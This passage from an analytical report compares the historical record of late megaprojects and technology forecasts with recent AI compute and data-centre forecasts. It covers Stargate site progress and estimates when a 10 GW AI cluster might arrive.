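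The 8.5% includes only projects that met both their budget and their schedule. Some of the 52% that overspent may also have opened on time, so the share on time could be anywhere from 8.5% to about 60%. This matters because a plant that costs double but opens on schedule still supports the demand-creates-supply argument. For the very largest projects, the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects Over Budget, Over Time, Over and Over* puts the share on schedule at about one in ten.

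Two studies break the results down by type of energy project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) compared dams with other projects in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme. They measured time from the decision to build until the start of commercial operation. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University (2025) studied 662 projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. On average, the projects cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer, according to Hurley's summary for the university. The delays in months below come from pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025), and the cost overrun for coal, gas and oil plants comes from Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*.

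| Type of project | Share late (Flyvbjerg and Budzier) | Average time overrun (Flyvbjerg and Budzier) | Average delay (Sovacool and Ryu) | Average cost overrun (Sovacool and Ryu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 93% of 191 | 65% | 35 months | 102.5% |
| Hydroelectric | 80% of 274 | 44% | 27 months | 36.7% |
| Coal, gas and oil | 76% of 124 | 36% | – | 9.7% |
| Wind | 64% of 53 | 22% | – | 5.2% |
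| Solar | 22% of 39 | 0% | About 1 month, if late | −2.2% |
| Transmission lines | 12% of 50 | 8% | About 1 month, if late | −3.6% |

Both studies rank solar and transmission highest and nuclear plants and dams lowest, though the solar and transmission samples are small. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that quick, modular projects do best, a description that also fits solar panels. They found no improvement in dams over 60 years. They blame optimism and political pressure for most overruns, because honest errors would have made some estimates too high and others too low.

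It is less clear whether size itself causes overruns. Sovacool and Ryu found that costs rise sharply above about 1,561 MW. The projects they studied cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of about two-thirds. The average project overran by 40%, so the expensive projects overran by more than the average. *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, an article in Grist, describes an earlier study of 401 electricity projects by Sovacool and colleagues. In that study, larger solar, wind, transmission and fuel-burning projects overran less often than smaller ones. The type of project is therefore a safer guide to overruns than its size.

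### Late projects and late industries

An industry can meet a forecast even if most of its projects are late. Suppose a forecast calls for 100 GW of new gas plants by a certain date, and three-quarters of plants open late, about the share that Flyvbjerg and Budzier found for plants that burn fuel. If developers start 100 GW, only 25 GW is ready on time, but if they start 400 GW, 100 GW is ready and the forecast holds. Something similar happened in the American gas boom, when builders put up far more plants than the country needed.

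An industry can also fall behind when its projects finish on time. Transmission lines have the best record in the table, but Power Magazine reports that American utilities completed only 322 miles of the highest-voltage lines in 2024, against an official target of 5,000 miles a year. Flyvbjerg and Budzier measure delay from the decision to build, so they do not count years spent on permits and in queues before that decision, and they leave out lines that never get approval.

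The record is much worse when counted from the announcement. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2024) followed all 137 projects in a worldwide database that planned to start making hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2022. Of the capacity that developers had announced by 2021, 2% opened on time, 42% was delayed and 56% disappeared. Even among projects that were under construction or had a final investment decision, only 15% of the capacity opened on time.

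This time the industry was late too, because almost nothing replaced the missing projects. But Odenweller and Ueckerdt point to a lack of customers willing to pay for expensive hydrogen, rising equipment costs and slow government support, so the case would probably count as untested under the scoring rule. It is better evidence of how far to trust announcements than of how quickly factories respond to demand.

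American data centres have a better record. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, used construction records from 2003 to 2025 and found that developers abandoned about 33% of projects at the planning stage. The rest took about a year to go from planning to construction. Most of those plans predate the AI boom, when applying for a place in several queues became common.

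### How accurate technology forecasts have been

A third kind of study looks at forecasts themselves. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked about 300 forecasts that named an event and a year. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that year, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead met this test, compared with 14% of longer ones.

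In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same test to forecasts for ten or more years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. She could establish the outcome of 435 forecasts and excluded 12 extreme misses, leaving 423. About 150 of these (35%) came true within the permitted time, and 236 (56%) came true at some point. A random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. Technology forecasts did slightly better than average, at 37%, and energy forecasts slightly worse, at 31%.

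Mullins also found that forecasts were right more often about whether something would happen than about when. In the 20 tested cases, 80% arrived eventually and 40% on time. Her rates are not directly comparable with these, because they include forecasts that failed for lack of demand and subjects such as population that have little to do with supply. The 30% rule also counts an early arrival as an error. The IEA's solar projection would fail because it was off by 14 years and the rule allows about six. Roosevelt's two-year plane target would pass because it was off by six months and the rule allows about seven.

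The two studies disagree on whether longer forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that they were, while Mullins found success rates of 33% to 37% whether the date was ten years away or more than twenty. Both found that forecasts were too early about as often as too late. Construction projects that miss their dates, by contrast, nearly always finish late. Their promoters promise short schedules to win contracts, an incentive that technology forecasters lack.

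Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at judging whether something would happen, while numerical methods were better at judging when. In Mullins's sample, 48% of forecasts from numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from expert panels, although nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 exercise by the RAND Corporation. The claim that demand will create supply resembles an expert's judgement, because it gives a reason to expect the supply but no calculation of when it will arrive.

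Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications correct, according to Kott and Perconti. These were mostly predictions that a technology would exist. One working machine can make such a prediction true, but a supply forecast comes true only if thousands are built.

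Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, warns in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the existing evaluations all have serious limitations. Mullins, for example, could not establish the outcome of 43% of the usable forecasts in her sample. If vague or obscure forecasts fail more often than clear ones, the true success rate is lower than the measured one.

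### Rates by type of bottleneck

The 20 tested cases fall into three groups. Nine depended mainly on making more of a known product: American electricity, planes, tanks, ships, power plants, solar panels, solar silicon, car chips and rubber. Six needed a new technical step: denser chips, EUV, clock speed, larger wafers, nitrogen and cellulosic ethanol. The other five were networks controlled by a monopoly or a government: farm electricity, fast home internet, telephones in the two countries, and the switchboards.

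There are too few cases for a single percentage to be precise, so the ranges below show what the result would be if the count had missed half as many cases as it included. At the low end, all the missed cases are failures, and at the high end, they are all on-time successes. Figures are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Bottleneck | On time | Plausible range | Reached eventually | Plausible range | Slip when late |
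|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory goods | 5 of 9 | 35–70% | 8 of 9 | 60–95% | 6 months to 2 years |
| New technical steps | 2 of 6 | 20–55% | 3 of 6 | 35–65% | 12 years (one case) |
| Permission-bound networks | 1 of 5 | 15–45% | 5 of 5 | 65–100% | 5 to almost 40 years |

The on-time ranges overlap, so the count alone cannot prove that factory goods are more likely to arrive on time. The project studies make this more likely, since solar farms assembled from identical panels were usually on time and nuclear plants almost never were. They also suggest that factory goods differ by how much construction they need. Gas turbines come from factories, but builders still have to assemble a plant around them, and three-quarters of fuel-burning plants opened late. The upper half of the range for factory goods therefore suits those that work soon after delivery, and the lower half suits equipment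 that needs a large construction project.

The true on-time rate for networks is probably in the upper half of the range, because most of these cases were recorded for their long waits. The length of the delays is more worrying. The shortest network delay was five years, more than twice the longest delay for factory goods.

New technical steps are the only group in which half the forecasts never came true. Both successes came by a different route from the one the forecaster expected, through synthetic ammonia instead of electric arcs and repeated exposures instead of EUV.

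## AI compute forecasts set against the record

Several forecasts of AI compute gave figures for 2025 or 2026, and the latest counts are good enough to test them. Some forecasters expected very fast growth. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast the size of the largest AI cluster, total AI investment and AI revenue. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, forecast how much power AI would need. Romeo Dean wrote the *Compute Forecast* (2025) for AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project.

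Others were more cautious. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that growth in the computing used to train the largest models would have to slow. In early 2024 the IEA forecast how much electricity AI data centres would use in 2026. Later that year Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated how large a single site could become, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

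The table counts computing in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Latest figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Largest AI site, 2026 | 1 GW | 1.25 GW, computers alone | Slightly low |
| Aschenbrenner | AI investment, 2026 | $500 billion | Nearly $700 billion | Low |
| Aschenbrenner | One company's yearly AI revenue, mid-2026 | $100 billion | Probably well below | High |
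| Patel and colleagues | AI computers worldwide, 2026 | 40 GW | 30–40 GW | About right |
| Patel and colleagues | AI power in the US, 2026 | 28 GW | 23–30 GW | About right |
| Dean | World's AI computing, end of 2025 | 18 million H100s | 20 million | Slightly low |
| Dean | World's AI power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 30 GW | Half the real figure |
| IEA | Electricity for AI, 2026 | 90 TWh | 175 TWh | Half the real figure |
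| Sevilla and colleagues | Largest site by 2030 | 1–5 GW | 1.25 GW in 2026 | Low end passed four years early |
| Lohn and Musser | Yearly growth in training compute | Well below 11.5-fold | About 3-fold | Right |

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI computers, so the 30 to 40 GW is an estimate, based on two calculations that roughly agree. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of computers, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it covered in September held about 44% of the world's AI computing. If that share still applies, the world has about 36 GW of AI computers.

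The other calculation starts from electricity. Gartner, a research firm, expects AI servers to use 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. At the end of 2026, they would be drawing about 24 GW on average. Data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, so the servers' total capacity would be 30 to 40 GW. The American range in the table assumes that three-quarters of that capacity is in the United States.

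Pandey and colleagues called SemiAnalysis's forecast of 28 GW "very accurate" a year before it came due. That was premature, but the forecast has turned out to be close. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expected the country to need 20 to 30 GW for AI by late 2027. That date now looks about a year too late.

#### Right about the chips, wrong about the power

Dean's forecast of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was within about 10% of the actual figure, but he forecast only half the power it would use. He assumed that data centres would need 750 watts per H100 equivalent, while the actual totals work out to 1,500. The newest sites are more efficient, but Colossus 2 still uses about 840 watts per H100 equivalent for the computers alone, which is more than the 700 watts Dean assumed for 2026 with cooling included.

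His figure for total compute at the end of 2026 is probably also low. If the world added about 11.5 million H100 equivalents in 2025 and additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the total would be about 49 million, compared with his 40 million.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts were also too low, except for revenue. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) puts data-centre investment by the largest technology companies at nearly $700 billion in 2026, which includes ordinary cloud computing but not smaller AI companies. Aschenbrenner expected AI to use electricity equal to 5% of American production in 2026. Gartner's figure of 175 TWh is 4% of that production, or between 5% and 6% with cooling.

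He expected one of the big technology companies to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by the middle of 2026, because OpenAI's revenue was doubling every six months. Microsoft reported in January 2025 that its AI revenue was running at $13 billion a year, up 175% from a year earlier. At that rate it would have been near $60 billion by mid-2026 and would reach $100 billion in early 2027. Revenue therefore probably fell short of his forecast even though investment exceeded it, which fits the worry that AI companies are spending faster than their revenue justifies.

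Lohn and Musser started from a trend in which the computing used by record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year. They calculated that if this continued, by 2026 a single training run would cost more than the whole American economy produces. Growth did slow. In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated it at about 3.2-fold a year, and the computing capacity of the largest site has since grown at about the same pace. But spending could rise much further than a cautious reader of their paper might have concluded. OpenAI's Abilene site alone cost about $31 billion, according to Epoch AI. Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend more on better methods, but we cannot test this by counting chips.

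If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 GW, the top of Sevilla and colleagues' range, in the summer of 2028.

Most of these forecasts covered only the next one or two years, for which much of the supply was already on order, so they did not test whether producers could respond to a new shortage. Forecasts for later dates differ much more. TechInsights expects data centres to add a little over 100 GW worldwide in the five years from 2026, less than a third of the 340 GW in Europe 2031's forecast for AI alone.

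### Which data centres opened on time

The totals arrived roughly on schedule even though individual sites often did not. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would each reach 1 GW of power for the whole site.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | Probably reached it by late March |
| Colossus 2 | February | Reached it between April and mid-June |
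| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March, as a borderline case | Still below 1 GW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May | Still below 1 GW in late November |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | Reached it around 1 November |

All five forecasts missed. The New Carlisle date comes from scaling the site's present power by the number of chips it had in March. The Atlanta and Prometheus entries use Epoch AI's estimates of 636 MW and 676 MW for the computers, plus its usual allowance for cooling.

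Part of the Prometheus miss was a counting error. In April, Epoch AI removed several buildings from its estimate after an expert explained that they were not for AI (*Changelog*, 2026). Epoch AI also says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it estimates at about 1 GW could be above or below that threshold.

The same November article was close on the largest site, Colossus 2. It forecast the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and by late November the site held about 1.475 million. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be complete by September 2027 but now expects the second quarter of 2028, according to its ranking of the largest sites.

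#### Sightline's count

Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, tracks 777 data centres of more than 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024, totalling 190 GW. Its figures for 2025 are widely quoted, but it is unclear whether the 26% it gives for delays refers to projects or capacity. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline as saying both that 26% of the 110 projects due that year were delayed and that "26% of expected capacity slipped". If the figure refers to projects, about 29 were late. If it refers to capacity, and nearly 6 GW opened, as Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports, developers had planned about 8 GW and 2 GW slipped. Developers quietly moved the opening dates of another 10% of projects.

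Nearly 6 GW was still a record. Olivia Wang, who co-wrote the report, told Latitude Media (2026) that developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the worst shortages of labour and equipment. She expected the 2026 projects to have more trouble.

For 2026, Sightline's forecast does refer to capacity. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW worldwide, across about 140 projects, and Sightline expected 30% to 50% of it not to open by the end of the year. That would leave 8 to 11 GW, well above the 2025 record. But only about 5 GW was under construction when Sightline counted, and a large site usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. If only that 5 GW opened on time, 69% of the scheduled capacity would be late, so Sightline's range is possible only if some developers build unusually fast.

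In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis dispute Sightline's analysis. They write that two technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. They think Sightline counted projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. One was Data City, a 5 GW campus whose 300 MW first phase was due that year. Satellite images showed no work on the site, and the developer's website had little beyond a contact button.

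They do report real delays among less experienced builders. The developer of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius promised 50 MW in four months but took 10 or 11. Core Scientific, which was converting sites in Texas and elsewhere for AI, was going to miss its target of 250 MW by the end of 2025. But SemiAnalysis's forecast for data centres that the largest technology companies build themselves in North America in 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months.

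The forecast's stability does not show that it is correct, and SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it is defending. SemiAnalysis's objection about early-stage projects is still persuasive, because it is consistent with the phantom requests in the Texas queue. A project with no land, equipment or customer is weak evidence of how quickly factories and builders respond to demand.

#### Satellite pictures and company denials

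SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images, found signs of delay at about 40% of the American AI data centres due in 2026. The Financial Times reported that projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied that their schedules had slipped.

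Satellite images are better at showing that a building is unfinished than that it is working. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings looked complete from above on 24 March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they began operating around 23 May. A missing roof three months before a site's opening date is therefore good evidence of a delay. The companies could still be telling the truth if they were using a revised schedule or counting a partial opening. SynMax sells its findings to investors, and its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) argues that most of the financial damage is still to come.

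Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50% to 60% of the capacity due in the next one or two years will open on time, and that American data centres of all kinds will need 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. Utility Dive still quoted the on-time figure in September, in Martucci (2026), *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, which also reported shortages of skilled workers and equipment and growing local opposition. Developers announce so much capacity that the industry can more than double while nearly half of what they announce opens late, as happened with American gas plants around 2000.

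### Stargate

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion programme of American data centres. By September they had sites for nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion of investment planned over the next three years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined seven sites in April 2026. The table gives the power for each whole site and adds later news.

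| Site | Planned size | Completion expected in April 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Third quarter of 2026 | All eight buildings probably running since about 1 November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | End of 2028 | No computers running in July |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | End of 2028 | SemiAnalysis now expects power in 2029 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | End of 2028 | No computers running in July |
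| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | End of 2028 | Foundations in February |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | End of 2028 | Foundations in March |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some land cleared by February |

Epoch AI first reported that Abilene was running 0.6 GW. Five days later, Oracle posted that only 200 MW of computers were operating there. Epoch AI then halved its figure to 0.3 GW and moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. In September, Oracle confirmed that it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

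In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing contracts for 10 GW in the United States by 2029. About 1.2 GW was running by November, nearly two years after Stargate was announced and about two years before most of the other sites are due. If 50% to 60% of the remaining 8.4 GW, the share Goldman Sachs expects for the industry, opens by the end of 2028, Stargate will have 5 to 6 GW by then.

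Abilene also provides some evidence about demand. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took an adjacent 900 MW site with the same builder, as we would expect if demand for such sites is real.

The New Mexico site shows how a rich buyer can solve one shortage and run into another. The developer planned to generate its own power with gas turbines, partly because of the long grid queue. Its application described 34 turbines of two makes for one of its two power plants, depending on which it could buy. State officials found that the plants could pollute too much to qualify for the simpler permit the developer wanted. In April 2026, the developer switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less.

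The fuel cells still needed gas, and the only planned supply was a new pipeline. In March, New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May FERC began a full review. The pipeline contract had promised gas by 15 August 2026. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power until 2029. The developers were able to buy a substitute for the turbines within months, but they have not found one for the pipeline permit.

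### From 1 gigawatt to 10

Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest cluster would grow from 1 GW in about 2026 to 10 GW in about 2028. The 2026 forecast came true, so the record of past technology forecasts can now help estimate when the 10 GW cluster will arrive.

1. Growing tenfold in two years requires growth of √10, or 3.2-fold, each year.
2. According to Epoch AI, the record for the power of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2^(12/10), or 2.3-fold a year.
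3. Two years at that pace gives growth of 5.3-fold. A site of 1 GW in mid-2026 would lead to one of 5.3 GW in mid-2028, a little over half the forecast.
4. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or 33 months. The trend therefore reaches 10 GW in spring 2029, about nine months after the forecast.

Starting from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW in late November 2026 gives almost the same date, May 2029. If Epoch AI's estimate for that site is wrong by a factor of 1.4, the date moves by five months. These figures include only the computers' power. If Aschenbrenner's 10 GW also includes cooling, the trend would reach it about four months sooner.

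Known construction plans point to a later date. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 GW of computers when complete in the second quarter of 2028. If the record size then doubled every ten months, it would reach 10 GW in early 2030. Plans tend to understate growth, since builders can expand a site or start a new one. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to pass 1.1 million H100 equivalents between July 2026 and October 2027, but Colossus 2 passed that mark by November 2026. A 10 GW site would be much harder to add at short notice, because Epoch AI found that sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach just 1 GW. At the typical cost Epoch AI gives, $44 billion per gigawatt of computers, 10 GW would cost $440 billion, nearly as much as all of Stargate.

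Adding the historical slips to Aschenbrenner's own date gives another estimate. Adding them to the date implied by the ten-month trend would count some delays twice, because the trend already includes the delays of the sites in it.

| What holds the site back | Past slip when late | First 10 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Mid-2028 |
| Factory goods, such as turbines, transformers and chips | 6 months to 2 years | End of 2028 to mid-2030 |
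| Permission, such as grid connections and pipelines | 5 years or more | Mid-2033 or later |

Mid-2028 is very unlikely, because Epoch AI knows of no site near that size under construction. The trend, the construction plans and the delays for factory goods are all consistent with a date between spring 2029 and mid-2030, so the best estimate is a delay of about one to two years.

Permitting problems could make the delay much longer. Ontiveros and colleagues report that permitting caused 29% of the changes to power project milestones in PJM from 2023 to early 2026, compared with 23% for supply chains. But a company refused a permit in one state can build in another, an option that farmers waiting for electricity did not have. The pipeline in New Mexico has caused a delay of about two years so far, not five. A delay into the 2030s is therefore possible but not the most likely result.

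#### The same forecast, counted in computing

The scoring rule uses computing power. Aschenbrenner expected the 2028 cluster to have the computing power of about 10 million H100s. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, slightly faster than his forecast required. At that rate, the record would grow from Colossus 2's 1.475 million to 10 million in 2.8 doublings, or 19 months, reaching it on time in mid-2028.

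The construction plans again suggest a slightly later date. In Epoch AI's June list, Meta's Hyperion site was due to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028. If the record then grew at the trend rate, it would reach 10 million ten months later, in November 2028.

The forecast's power target could be met one to two years late, and its computing target only a few months late. If the site opened in 2028, the verdict would be "held by substitution", because better chips would have taken the place of some of the power plants. This depends on chips improving as quickly as they have since 2024, which would take a hard technical step, and such steps had the worst record in the historical cases.

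Developers could also link several sites, each of which would need a much smaller grid connection. Epoch AI has described a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. OpenAI and Anthropic should each have 5 to 6 GW in total by the end of 2026, according to forecasts quoted by Epoch AI, so the largest companies will probably have 10 GW in total long before any of them has it at one site. Dean expected the leading company to have 10 GW by December 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast is slightly higher.

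### Why AI may do better than the older cases

AI companies have far more money than most earlier buyers, relative to the cost of the scarce parts. At one Ohio site, Meta's supplier combined five types of turbine and engine, which Pandey and colleagues interpret as buying whatever would arrive on time. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* reports that SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, charges $30 million to $50 million a year per megawatt. At Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost of a data centre, that covers the whole cost in about 12 to 18 months. No utility in the 1970s could have recovered the cost of a reactor so quickly. SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to reach 10 GW across its sites in 2027.

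However, money is less plentiful than it was. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace. Epoch AI found in a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the next obstacle, but lenders can change their minds faster than factories can be built or cancelled.

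AI companies also order earlier than most buyers in the historical cases. OpenAI had contracts for more than 10 GW three years before its deadline, and SemiAnalysis reports that Microsoft signed binding contracts for another 10 GW in the first part of 2026. Solar companies refused to make such commitments before the polysilicon shortage. An order placed three years ahead can allow enough time to deliver a turbine or build a chip factory, so delays for factory-made goods may be closer to six months than two years. Early orders help much less with permits, because a regulator can still reject a project after its equipment has arrived.

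The bottleneck in AI has kept moving, so no single shortage has stopped growth for long. But a forecaster who correctly predicts the end of the power shortage can still expect new compute too early, because the next shortage may be in an industry with longer lead times. The forecasts for 2026 mostly relied on supplies that could expand quickly or be taken from other customers. By 2028 there will be much less capacity to take from other customers, since AI should already be using most of TSMC's 3-nanometre output.
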